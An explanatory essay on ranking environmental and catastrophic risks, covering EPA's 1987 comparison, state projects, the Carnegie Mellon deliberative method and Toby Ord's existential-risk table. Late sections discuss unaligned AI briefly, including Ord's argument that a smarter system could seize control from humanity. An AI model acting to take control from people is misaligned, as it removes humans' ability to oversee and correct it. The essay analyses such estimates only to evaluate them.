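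In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups to judge the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies. The groups were 30 college students, 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 25 members of a business and professional club, and 15 people who worked in risk assessment. The students and the League members both ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it 20th. But the experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them 22nd.

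The experts' ratings closely followed statistical estimates of annual deaths, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with about 0.5 to 0.6 for the lay groups. However, when asked to estimate deaths in a normal year, the students and League members gave nuclear power the lowest toll of anything on the list. They still rated it as risky, partly because many of them thought a disastrous year could kill tens of thousands. They also saw it as unfamiliar, involuntary and dreadful. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what "risk" should include, so the experts' closer match to the death statistics does not show that their judgment was better.

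In 2001 the researchers Gene Rowe and George Wright questioned whether the studies supported any general claim about experts. They reviewed nine comparisons of expert and lay judgment and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently from the public, or more accurately. The 15 experts in the 1979 study included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, and nobody could have been an expert on all 30 hazards, which ranged from surgery to skiing. In later studies the experts and the public also often differed in age, sex or education, which affect how people rate risks.

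A toxicologist who has studied benzene probably knows more about its effects than most voters do, and Rowe and Wright did not show otherwise. But a ranking panel asks the toxicologist to compare benzene with habitat loss, and the studies give little reason to trust expert judgment on such comparisons.

Hornstein complained that the experts' models were slanted toward "real" risks and gave too little weight to worst cases. Esty replied that analysts could correct this, for instance by including small chances of severe harm in the expected loss. At the time, the White House budget office had the opposite complaint, that EPA's cautious assumptions exaggerated some risks and so distorted priorities. Senator Joseph Lieberman noted that some experts thought EPA was not cautious enough, because it concentrated on cancer and neglected harm to the nervous system and to reproduction. Better data and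 clearer rules could narrow all these disagreements.

Hornstein also expected a technical process to favour the interest groups that can regularly pay for scientists, economists and lawyers. Esty answered that open analysis with clear decision rules gives lobbyists less influence than making decisions without analysis. The existing system was open to other pressures too. One official told Shifrin that a former EPA administrator had joked about measuring environmental risks as "risks to the Administrator". But Esty was defending a process with clear rules, which the 1987 comparison had lacked.

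The Contract with America, the Republican programme for the 1994 congressional elections, gave the critics further reason for suspicion. It called for every rule that affected more than 100 people or cost more than $1 million to be analysed against 23 criteria. Esty, who wanted EPA to use more risk analysis, thought this was meant to hamstring the agency. By then Carol Browner, who ran EPA under President Clinton, had dropped risk from the agency's guiding principles, reportedly at the request of environmental groups. Esty considered this a mistake because it left their opponents to design risk analysis.

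### Distribution and consent

A national total does not show who bears the harm. Mirer asked how scientists should choose between a high risk to the few people who apply pesticides and a small risk to everyone who eats the residues. The 1987 cancer group had ranked risks by total cases, which put the risk to pesticide workers well below the risk from residues in food. At the Annapolis conference, the sociologist Robert Bullard addressed how the harm was distributed, and his chapter, *Unequal Environmental Protection* (1994), discussed how to bring environmental justice into official decisions.

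The cost of reducing a risk can also fall unevenly. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who supported ranking, pointed out that coal miners in Appalachia would pay far more than the average citizen to reduce acid rain.

The board responded by recommending that EPA estimate risks for the most exposed and most sensitive groups as well as for the whole population. An analyst can then show in one table the total cases, the highest individual risk and the income of the people affected. This largely answers the complaint that totals hide who is harmed. Someone must still judge how many extra cases across the country would be acceptable in order to protect a small group at high risk, which requires the same kind of weighting as comparing deaths with damage to ecosystems.

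Consent is harder to add to the table. Mott observed that people object more to risks that others impose on them than to risks they choose. The philosopher Mark Sagoff compared terrorism with lightning. From 1987 to 1989 terrorists neither killed nor injured anyone in the United States, while lightning killed more than 200 people, yet Americans worried more about terrorism. Sagoff thought they were right to, because terrorism shows contempt for the principles of civil life. By the same reasoning, a company that handles toxic waste carelessly wrongs its neighbours in a way that radon seeping naturally into a basement does not. He concluded that a society may rightly spend more on a small risk that outrages people than on a larger one that does not.

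Sagoff's comparison is weaker as evidence about the size of the risks. Terrorist deaths come rarely and in large numbers, so three years with few deaths are a poor guide to the danger. The attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Some of the worry about terrorism may have been a sensible response to its worst case. But his claim about toxic waste does not depend on the comparison. Criminal law punishes people partly to uphold the rule against harming others without justification, and Sagoff thought environmental law should do the same.

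Steve Symms, a Republican senator from Idaho, made the opposing case that tackling anything but the highest risk first throws away lives. If the money spent on a waste site could have prevented more deaths elsewhere, then spending it there because of outrage means more people die overall. The two men disagreed about whether EPA exists only to reduce harm or also to stop wrongdoing. Analysts could add voluntariness to a ranking as another attribute, as they can with income or age, but this would not settle how many lives it is right to give up to prevent a wrong.

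### Ranking hazards or ranking solutions

Symms compared EPA to a borrower with several loans, who saves most by paying off the one with the highest interest rate first. The comparison undermines the policy he wanted, "highest risk first", because the size of a hazard is like the size of a loan. Neither shows how much each dollar spent will save, as an interest rate does.

The defenders of ranking conceded much of this point. Al Alm, a former deputy administrator of EPA who had served on the board's committee, wrote that managers ultimately had to rank the possible reductions in risk. Deisler said that a list of risks is not a list of priorities. The board itself advised weighing the risks first and then looking for the most cost-effective ways to reduce them, and one of its subcommittees drew up 60 possible measures for 13 problems.

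Many critics thought starting from a list of hazards would still lead an agency to overlook some of the best measures. Bernard Goldstein, himself a risk scientist, argued that a budget guided by measurable risk favours problems that already exist over those that have not yet begun. His example was the Ames test, a quick laboratory check for whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. A manufacturer that gets a positive result abandons the chemical, so nobody is exposed and the harm avoided never appears in a ranking. The test came out of years of basic research into how cancer develops, which would have been hard to justify by any particular risk on a list.

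The board had partly anticipated this. It wanted EPA to favor preventing pollution over cleaning it up, and to set up a formal system for spotting emerging risks. A panel could add possible future hazards to its list, but it would have even less data for scoring them.

In *Lessons from Federal Pesticide Regulation* (1993), Hornstein instead proposed a "cause-oriented approach" that would create incentives for more sustainable farming. Reducing pesticide use would lower the risk to workers who apply pesticides and to people who eat the residues, two risks that EPA's staff had ranked as separate problems. The board gave the similar example of saving energy, which slows the build-up of greenhouse gases, cleans the air and reduces oil imports. A ranking of hazards divides the benefits of such a measure among several entries, so the measure's full value is easy to miss.

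The size of a hazard is also a poor guide to how much money a programme needs to work at all. Shifrin describes a request for $11.3 million for research on preventing pollution, less than the cost of cleaning up a single failed recycling plant. A research programme below a certain size may produce nothing useful, so an agency that divided its budget in proportion to risk could end up with several programmes too small to be worth funding.

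Mott objected to setting priorities at all. She compared it to battlefield triage, where the problems at the top get attention and the rest languish, and thought the country should find the money to tackle them all. Lee Thomas, who had commissioned the 1987 study, replied that "when everything is a priority, nothing is a priority". Rowland added that without risk analysis, important problems that bring politicians no reward may go unaddressed. Thomas and Rowland have the stronger argument, because Congress was already leaving some problems aside, and a larger budget would not have changed how it chose which ones.

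Some risks would have to be compared even if money were unlimited, because reducing one can increase another. Esty cites *Risk vs. Risk*, a 1995 collection edited by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, which includes a chapter on chlorine in drinking water. Using less chlorine lowers the risk of cancer, but the resulting increase in waterborne disease would probably outweigh the benefit. A water authority has to compare these two risks, but it does not need to know where either stands on a national list, because it is judging the effects of a single measure.

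In *Can Comparative Risk Be Used to Develop Better Environmental Decisions?* (1997), Jones drew on his experience of EPA-sponsored state and local projects. Participants typically planned to rank risks and then assess the cost and feasibility of solutions. The second stage was less rigorous than the first, and they usually abandoned the attempt to set priorities. Jones suspected this was partly because legislatures and agencies were already setting priorities through their budgets, and the projects rarely had enough political power to change them.

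## Repeating the exercise: US state rankings and the Carnegie Mellon method

The state and local projects seldom changed budgets, but they repeated EPA's 1987 experiment with new people in new places, so their results give some idea of how stable such a ranking is. By 2001, all ten EPA regional offices and more than 30 states and municipalities had completed a project. Konisky (2001), in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, counts 142 projects, 82 of them for single counties in Mississippi. Leaving out the single-county projects, he compared 39 rankings of risks to human health from 36 projects. Three of the projects, including EPA's 1987 study, had two rankings each because they ranked cancer separately from other illnesses.

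No two projects used the same list of problems. Minnesota ranked feedlots, and Arizona ranked allergens and valley fever, a fungal infection that people catch by breathing in dust. Some projects numbered their problems and others sorted them into grades. To compare them, Konisky merged similar entries into broad categories and converted every ranking to high, medium or low. In a numbered list, the top third became high and the bottom third low. In a graded list, the top grade became high, the bottom grade low, and everything in between medium. This conversion is rough. For example, Arkansas used five grades, so its medium-high and low-medium problems both became medium.

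He then averaged the ratings for each category, scoring high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1. The counts below come from Konisky's *Comparative Risk Projects* (1999), a working paper on the same 39 rankings.

| Problem | Rankings that listed it | High | Medium | Low | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | 36 | 29 | 7 | 0 | 2.81 |
| Outdoor air pollution | 37 | 20 | 17 | 0 | 2.54 |
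| Lead | 17 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2.41 |
| Food quality | 18 | 7 | 11 | 0 | 2.39 |
| Pesticides | 23 | 8 | 14 | 1 | 2.30 |
| Ozone depletion | 18 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Toxic chemicals at work and at home | 19 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2.11 |
| Drinking water pollution | 30 | 6 | 21 | 3 | 2.10 |
| Hazardous waste | 32 | 3 | 24 | 5 | 1.94 |
| Radiation other than indoor radon | 25 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 1.72 |
| Climate change | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.56 |
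| Leaking storage tanks | 27 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 1.52 |

Indoor air pollution, which includes radon and tobacco smoke, ranked high on 29 of the 36 lists it appeared on and never ranked low. Leaking storage tanks never ranked high. Hazardous waste, the public's main worry in the polls of the 1980s, ranked high on only three of 32 lists. Rankings of toxic chemicals varied the most, with a nearly even split among the three ratings. Climate change appeared on only nine lists, usually near the bottom, but the lists covered only human health.

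The agreement on indoor air is impressive, but the 29 high ratings were not independent of one another. Most of the lists resembled EPA's 1987 list, and a guidebook EPA published in 1993 became a common starting point. Projects also borrowed one another's evidence. According to Minard's *A focus on risk* (1991), Vermont's analysts relied heavily on data from earlier projects for indoor air pollution, ozone depletion and climate change. If EPA's original radon estimate had been ten times too high, many of the later panels would probably have repeated the error.

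The results depend heavily on who writes the list of problems, as the example of lead shows. Lead received fewer than half as many high ratings as outdoor air, but fewer than half as many projects had listed it. Projects that included lead rated it high 53% of the time, compared with 54% for outdoor air. Konisky acknowledges that his method treats a missing problem as a minor one, though the organisers may have left it out because another agency was responsible for it.

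### One pollutant or all air pollution

Konisky used two rules to rate a category that a project had split into several entries. The "highest" rule, which produced the table above, gives the category the rating of its worst component. The "average" rule gives it the mean of the component ratings, rounded to the nearest rating.

Arizona had six entries for air pollution. It rated radon, tobacco smoke and fine particulates high; hazardous air pollutants medium; and asbestos and the remaining outdoor pollutants low. Applying both rules to these ratings shows how the result changes as the category widens.

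| Category | Arizona's ratings | "Highest" rule | "Average" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particulates alone | High | High | High |
| Asbestos alone | Low | Low | Low |
| Outdoor air | High, medium, low | High | Medium |
| Indoor air | High, high, low | High | Medium |
| All air pollution | Three high, one medium, two low | High | Medium |

Konisky's comparison lists Arizona's outdoor air as medium under both rules. This looks like an error because the state rated one of the three components high.

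Across all 39 rankings, switching from the highest rule to the average rule cut the number of high ratings for outdoor air from 20 to 13. Its average score fell from second to fourth, behind lead and food quality. Projects had split outdoor air more often than any other category and had rated the pieces very differently. Indoor air lost only two of its high ratings and stayed first.

Both rules distort the ratings. If every component has an independent one-in-three chance of a high rating, a project with a single entry for outdoor air will rate it high a third of the time. Under the highest rule, a project with three entries will do so 70% of the time, although the air is no dirtier. The average rule errs in the other direction, because adding a minor pollutant makes the category look safer. Arizona's indoor air would have averaged high without its entry for asbestos.

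Merging also makes the rankings less useful to officials, because a state that learns that indoor air is its worst health risk still doesn't know whether to act on radon or tobacco smoke. Konisky would have preferred narrower categories in some cases, but many projects had ranked outdoor air as a single entry, and he could not split those entries afterwards.

The same effect had pushed the common outdoor pollutants far down EPA's cancer list in 1987. Hammitt thought that ranking measures instead of risks would avoid this problem, since analysts could group measures that reduce risk by a similar amount per dollar. That requires cost estimates, which most of the projects lacked when they made their rankings.

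### Vermont's citizens

EPA's own staff did the ranking in 1987, but in Vermont a committee of 20 citizens chose the problems, approved the criteria and made the final rankings. State employees analysed each problem's effects on health, ecosystems and quality of life. Jonathan Lash, who later co-chaired the Science Advisory Board's committee, started the Vermont project in 1988 as head of the state's environmental agency.

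The committee began by asking Vermonters what worried them and why. It held 11 public forums and received more than 400 replies to a survey. It used the answers to draw up seven criteria for quality of life, covering fairness, economic well-being, the beauty of the landscape, recreation, community ties, peace of mind and the interests of later generations. The fairness criterion included much of the outrage people felt at risks imposed on them, and the participants found it easy to apply.

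Economic well-being was harder to assess. Minard, who directed the project, recalled in Resources magazine in 1996 that the economists were rarely willing to add up the damage from a problem because so many of the costs were missing. Washington and Colorado also set aside most of their economic analyses, partly because they feared that dollar figures would drive every later decision. Minard concluded that no single unit was adequate, not even money. Vermont's committee nevertheless produced a combined ranking of health, ecological and quality-of-life risks, something EPA's staff had refused to do. The committee used no formula, and Minard thought the only workable rule was to be open about which values had counted most.

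Vermonters who answered the survey worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air and radon. After a year of study, the committee put indoor air and radon among the highest risks and drinking water in the middle. This suggests that much of the gap between public and expert rankings came from the public's lack of information. But the committee had learned about the risks mainly from the state's own analysts, and a year with them may have changed the members' outlook as well as their knowledge.

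### How the Carnegie Mellon method works

Vermont could not tell whether 20 other citizens would have produced the same list. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, found that most other earlier rankings also had this problem, because nobody had tested whether the results were valid or reproducible. Projects had also varied widely in their categories and in the attributes they used to compare hazards, such as deaths per year or reversibility. The written materials had not helped participants compare hazards on all the attributes that mattered.

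The team worked mainly at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) wrote in a *2000 Progress Report* to EPA that loose methods had done little damage in EPA's regional projects, because a main purpose of those projects was to get people talking. But an agency that wants to base decisions on a ranking needs a procedure that someone has justified and tested.

Their method starts with experts, who decide which hazards to rank and how to divide them. Sulphur pollution from a power station could be listed under power stations, sulphur oxides, outdoor air or lung disease. The team recommended categories that match the organisation responsible for managing the risks. This makes a ranking easier to act on, but EPA's 1987 list followed the same principle and missed habitat destruction as a result. The method does give every participant the same list, so two groups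 won't disagree only because they divided up air pollution differently.

The experts then choose the attributes. Some measure harm, such as average deaths per year or the greatest number of deaths in one event. Others are qualities that Slovic and his colleagues had found to influence lay judgments, such as how much people can control their exposure and how well scientists understand the hazard.

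For each hazard, the experts write a summary sheet in a fixed format, usually four pages long. The first page has a table of the hazard's value on every attribute. The remaining pages explain how the hazard does harm, who is exposed to it and what people are already doing about it. Because every table lists the same attributes, participants can compare all the hazards on any one of them.

The ranking session can take five or six hours. Participants first read the sheets and rank the hazards on their own. They then state how much each attribute matters to them, and the organisers use the answers to calculate a second ranking for each person. Participants compare the two and may revise their original. Next, the group discusses the hazards and agrees on a joint ranking. Finally, participants rank the hazards individually again, so that anyone who gave way in the discussion can still dissent.

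### Checking a ranking against stated weights

The calculated ranking tests whether people's overall judgments fit what they say they care about. In a simple version, the analyst rescales each attribute to a scale of 0 to 100, multiplies each value by the weight the participant gives that attribute, and adds up the results for each hazard. For example, a parent ranking three hazards at a school might give 50% of the weight to average deaths, 20% to deaths in the worst event and 30% to illness and injury.

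| Hazard | Average deaths (50%) | Worst event (20%) | Illness and injury (30%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 100 | 10 | 40 | 64 |
| Infectious disease | 40 | 20 | 100 | 54 |
| Fire | 20 | 100 | 10 | 33 |

If the parent had put fire first, the two rankings would conflict. Perhaps the parent had not realized how rarely schools burn down, in which case the direct ranking should change. Fire would come first in the calculated ranking if the worst event received a little over 40% of the weight and the other two attributes split the rest in the same proportion as before. A parent who finds that figure reasonable should change the weights instead. The parent may also care about something that none of the attributes captures, which the calculation would not reveal.

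In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (2001), Morgan, DeKay and colleagues tried both procedures with 218 risk managers. The test used an invented middle school and the team's descriptions of 22 health and safety risks to its students. Because the school was invented, nobody had a programme there to defend, unlike EPA's staff in 1987. Participants also received a large chart that ranked all 22 risks on each attribute.

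The direct and calculated rankings agreed reasonably well, both for individuals and for groups. The researchers took this as a sign that both procedures measure the same underlying idea of riskiness. Different groups also produced similar rankings. The average correlation between two participants' rankings rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.86 at the end.

Participants often agreed on the ranking but disagreed about how much each attribute mattered. This can happen when the hazards that score badly on one attribute also score badly on most others, because any reasonable weights then give nearly the same order. In the example with the parent, each hazard is the worst on a different attribute, so the ranking depends entirely on the weights. Morgan and colleagues found that people agreed less, and the two procedures gave less consistent results, for a set of risks they called high-variance. Agreement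 on hazards that are easy to rank is therefore a poor guide to how the method will perform on hard ones.

The rise in agreement could reflect learning or pressure to conform. Participants' final rankings matched their group's ranking more closely than their own first attempts, which fits either explanation. Participants gave an average rating of 5.12 on a scale from 0 to 6 for how well their groups had considered different points of view, but people who drift towards a majority do not always notice it. Having participants make their final rankings in private is a better safeguard against conformity, though they did so after hours of discussion.

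A more basic limit is that these tests measure consistency, and people can rank hazards consistently using wrong information. Both procedures use the same summary sheets, so if a sheet had overstated the deaths from a hazard, the direct and calculated rankings could have agreed perfectly and both placed that hazard too high.

The team then extended the method to ecological risks, using an invented county in the Midwest that contained the school. In their report to EPA, Morgan and colleagues also argued that decision makers need more than the final list. They drafted a "thick description" of earlier results, which sets out where participants agreed and disagreed, and which risks were likely to cause trouble. They also planned an experiment that would give some participants only tables of numbers for hazards labelled "Risk A" and "Risk B", to find out how much a hazard's name affects its rank.

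### Hurricanes, pandemics and nuclear terrorism

In the autumn of 2012, researchers applied the method, which had been used for schools and pollution, to disasters that could kill thousands. With funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, they paid 26 members of the public $100 each to rank ten hazards to the United States. The participants met in three groups, one in Pittsburgh and two in Santa Monica, California. Their summary sheets described each hazard on 17 attributes, including psychological damage, disruption of government and the number of households displaced.

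| Hazard | Rank by expected deaths | Average of individual rankings | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hurricanes | 4 (tied) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Tornadoes | 4 (tied) | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Terrorist bombing | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Toxic chemical accident | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
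| Oil spill | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthrax attack | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Participants on average worried more about natural disasters than about terrorism, even though terrorism has many of the features that usually increase fear. Their ranking was close to one based on expected deaths, with a correlation of 0.83. In the department's own strategic review, by contrast, four of the six main drivers of risk concerned terrorism and only one concerned natural disasters. The 26 participants were volunteers, most of whom had answered online advertisements, so they were not representative of the American public. Their rankings still show that well-informed lay people do not always put the most frightening hazard first.

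The groups disagreed far more about nuclear terrorism than about any other hazard, ranking it third, first and sixth. The participants disagreed about the facts as well as about values. Some argued that no terrorist had ever detonated a nuclear weapon, so the chance must be low. Others replied that weapons keep advancing and spreading, so an attack was bound to happen eventually. They could not settle the argument from the summary sheet, because its estimates for this hazard had the widest range of the ten. Discussion can correct a participant who doesn't know how many people influenza kills, but it helps much less when the experts who wrote the sheet don't know how likely an attack is either.

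Recent news may also have affected the results. Hurricane Sandy struck the East Coast between the first and second sessions. The group that met before the storm ranked hurricanes fourth, and the two that met afterwards ranked them third and second. The researchers found no statistically significant change, but with so few people they could have detected only a large one. The later groups also met in a different state.

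A stronger test compares the method with a simpler alternative. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared rankings from the method's workshops with those from the American Life Panel, a nationally representative survey run by the research organisation RAND. The survey was meant to capture quick, intuitive reactions, while the workshops were meant to capture slow, deliberate reasoning. The workshop rankings appeared better informed and showed less evidence of bias. This supports the method, but the national sample and the few workshop volunteers from two cities differed in other ways besides how long they spent thinking.

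### Ranks without sizes

Officials at the Department of Homeland Security had the more practical objection that a ranking does not show how much larger one risk is than the next. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) describes the department's effort to set priorities among threats that cross the border, including terrorism, smuggling, illegal immigration, disease and invasive species. The department wanted to identify the threats that stood out from the rest, and it could not do that from a ranking.

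The objection is correct, and it applies to nearly every ranking that Konisky reviewed. A panel could supply part of the missing information by saying, for example, that it is three times as concerned about hurricanes as about oil spills. That ratio would measure the panel's concern and shouldn't be read as a ratio of expected deaths. The summary sheets already contain better evidence on expected deaths, at least for hazards with a long record.

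### What a sheet on AI would need

Nobody appears to have run the Carnegie Mellon method with AI among the hazards. The closest hazard included so far is cyberattacks. RAND included AI in its 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risks but chose not to rank the hazards.

The main obstacle is writing the summary sheet. The researchers who prepared the ten homeland security sheets reviewed more than 400 reports and still had to rely heavily on judgment for rare events. For AI, the experts would first have to decide whether misalignment and misuse belong in one entry or two. Some attributes would then be fairly easy to fill in for misalignment. Individuals have little control over their exposure, scientific understanding is poor, and a single event could kill the whole human population.

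Average deaths per year would be much harder to estimate, because it requires a probability. If misalignment had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people in a given year, the sheet would show 8,000 expected deaths. At one in 10,000, it would show 800,000. The format allows low, best and high estimates, so the experts could enter both figures, but a similarly wide range left the 2012 groups unable to agree on nuclear terrorism. To give a panel more useful information, someone would have to defend a best estimate of the probability.

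## Toby Ord's table of existential risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the probability that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. The figures below come from Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
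| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

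The row for unforeseen risks serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, although Ord had no operating record to estimate it from. The rows add up to 19%, or about 18% if the risks are independent, which is consistent with Ord's total of 1 in 6 after rounding. AI makes up more than half of the total.

In the caption, Ord wrote that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", so engineered pandemics could rank above AI. Even if the risk from nuclear war were three times Ord's estimate and the risk from AI a third of his estimate, nuclear war would pose only about a tenth of the risk from AI. In the commentary *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird questions whether anyone knows these risks even to the nearest factor of ten. If each figure could be ten times too high or too low, the risks from AI and nuclear war could both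 be 1 in 100.

Aird also could not tell what "unaligned AI" covers. Ord writes mostly about a system that seizes control from humanity, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines. He does not make clear whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes them, so the estimate may cover more than misalignment.

The total assumes that people will act to reduce the risks. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord put the total at about 1 in 3 if humanity mostly keeps ignoring them. EPA's staff had estimated the risk that remained under the controls of 1987, whereas Ord estimated the risk that will remain under controls that nobody has introduced yet. He expected near misses with AI and engineered pandemics to prompt much of the extra effort, so those two rows probably understate the danger of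 doing nothing more.

### One endpoint for every hazard

In his table, Ord treats extinction, unrecoverable collapse and lasting dystopia as the same outcome, the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so he does not have to weigh deaths against damaged ecosystems. Ranking the hazards by probability therefore also ranks them by expected loss, which gave him the single list that EPA's staff had declined to produce.

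The drawback is that the table excludes any disaster from which humanity recovers, however many people it kills. Ord reached his figure for nuclear war by multiplying a 5% chance of a full-scale war this century by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. If each of the other 98% of those wars killed a billion people, the expected loss would be 49 million deaths, but the table would not change. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) notes that Ord accepts that disasters could kill billions, and such disasters are probably far likelier than the outcomes he counts.

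The choice of endpoint also explains why natural pandemics rank so low. In 2012, the members of the public who ranked ten disasters put pandemic influenza first, using sheets that emphasised deaths and disruption. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at a tenth of that from nuclear war, because even a terrible pandemic would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild.

Ord also tries to account for some indirect effects, which he calls risk factors. He guessed that ruling out war between great powers for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, or 1.7 percentage points, which is 17 times his figure for nuclear war and about half his figure for engineered pandemics. He also guessed that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point by making other risks worse, up to ten times its direct contribution. A list of underlying causes would therefore look quite different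 from his list of direct ones.

Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity can no longer prevent it. For an asteroid, that might be the last day a deflection mission or a food stockpile could have worked. Similarly, warming can count as a catastrophe of this century even if the collapse comes much later.

Ord describes the 1 in 6 as the chance that humanity loses its potential, which can happen even if people survive. Readers often take it to be the chance of extinction, and Ord corrected Wiblin and colleagues when they introduced the rows that way.

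### From asteroid counts to judgments about AI

The asteroid figure has the best evidence behind it. Astronomers think they have found all four of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 10 kilometres, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. They have also found about 95% of the roughly 920 that are between 1 and 10 kilometres wide. The chance of one of the largest hitting Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. For the coming century it is at most a hundredth of that, because none of the known ones is on course to hit. Ord's figure also covers comets, which are harder to detect and deflect, and it includes his guess about whether humanity would recover.

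For natural hazards as a whole, Ord relied on humanity's record of survival. If the risk of extinction per century is r, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*, is:

(1 − r)^2000

If the natural risk of extinction were 1% per century, humanity's chance of surviving this long would be about 2 in a billion. *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)* gives 0.34% as an almost certain upper limit on the true risk, since at that level the chance would still be only about 1 in 1,000. Its best estimate is below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Ord's table gives a lower figure, 1 in 10,000, for all natural risks together.

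This argument works only for extinction, not collapse, and only for hazards that have not changed much. Ord admits that it fits pandemics imperfectly, because air travel has made them more dangerous and medicine has made them less so. Another problem is that nobody can look back on a record that includes their own species' extinction, so survivors would see a clean record even if their ancestors had been very lucky. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) discusses this problem.

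No such record exists for engineered pandemics. Ord rates them over 300 times riskier than natural ones because natural selection does not favour a virus that kills every host, whereas a weapons programme or a cult might try to create one. This is a good reason to rate engineered pandemics higher, but it does not explain why the figure should be 1 in 30 instead of 1 in 300.

Ord reached the AI figure in two steps. He estimated a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, roughly in line with surveys of AI experts and the public. He then gave humanity an 80% chance of keeping control of its future if that happens. He argued that humans control the fate of orangutans largely because humans are more intelligent, so a more intelligent system could take that position from humans. He also said that the researchers trying to align such systems found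 the problem extremely difficult.

Multiplying the two steps, 50% × 20%, gives 10%. Raising the first step to 100% would only double the result. The second step could change it much more, since lowering 20% to 1% would cut the result to 1 in 200. The second step also has less evidence behind it.

Beard and his co-authors examined 66 sources that quantify existential or similarly extreme risks. They found that 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. They also rated the methods informally.

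| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Usefulness for policy | Some hazards it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from past events | Low | Low | Low | Volcanoes, asteroids, nuclear war |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | High | Asteroids, climate change, pandemics |
| One person's judgment | Low to medium | Very low | Low | Climate change, nuclear war |
| Averaging a survey of experts | Medium | Low | Low | AI, nuclear war |
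| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Pandemics, nuclear war |

By these ratings, a figure taken from history is no more rigorous than one person's judgment. The review has examples to support this, though it seems harsh. Two estimates of the danger from laboratory research on influenza used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than 10 million. Many volcanologists consider a widely cited frequency for supervolcanic eruptions pessimistic. The asteroid figure deserves more trust because astronomers can model the orbits of individual objects.

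Ord's AI figure combines surveys with one person's judgment. Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use more structured methods for AI, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Forecasting tournaments have since tried a similar approach.

Ord presented his numbers only as personal estimates. He thought it would be "almost irresponsible" to call a risk serious without telling readers whether he meant one in a million or something far higher. Paté-Cornell's complaint about words such as "small" supports him. A numerical estimate lets readers see exactly what they are disagreeing with, even if they have no reason to adopt it.

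### Rival estimates

Aird's database shows some of those disagreements. It includes a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, and estimates from *Critical review of The Precipice*, in which Fodor (2020) argued that Ord had greatly overestimated the risks from AI and engineered pandemics.

| Hazard | Ord | 2008 survey (median) | Pamlin and Armstrong | Fodor |
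|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 5% | 0–10% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 2% | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 0.005% | None given |
| Climate change | 0.1% | None given | 0.01% | None given |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0001% | None given |

The columns measure slightly different things. For example, the survey's figures are for extinction by 2100, and Fodor considered only one route to catastrophe from AI. But differences in wording are unlikely to explain why the highest figure for engineered pandemics is about 33,000 times the lowest.

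The estimates differ less in how they rank the risks than in the probabilities they assign. Ord, the survey and Fodor all rank AI above engineered pandemics, although the survey gave weapons made with molecular nanotechnology the same 5% as AI. In Pamlin and Armstrong's report, the range for AI starts at zero, so AI could rank first or last. Aird warns that many estimators had seen or discussed one another's figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

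### Four risks after four years

Ord reviewed his four main risks in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the world was no longer heading for the highest emissions scenario. Scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the danger had been smaller than he feared. When a reader pointed out that scientists now expected worse damage at a given temperature, Ord agreed that "mixed" might be a better summary.

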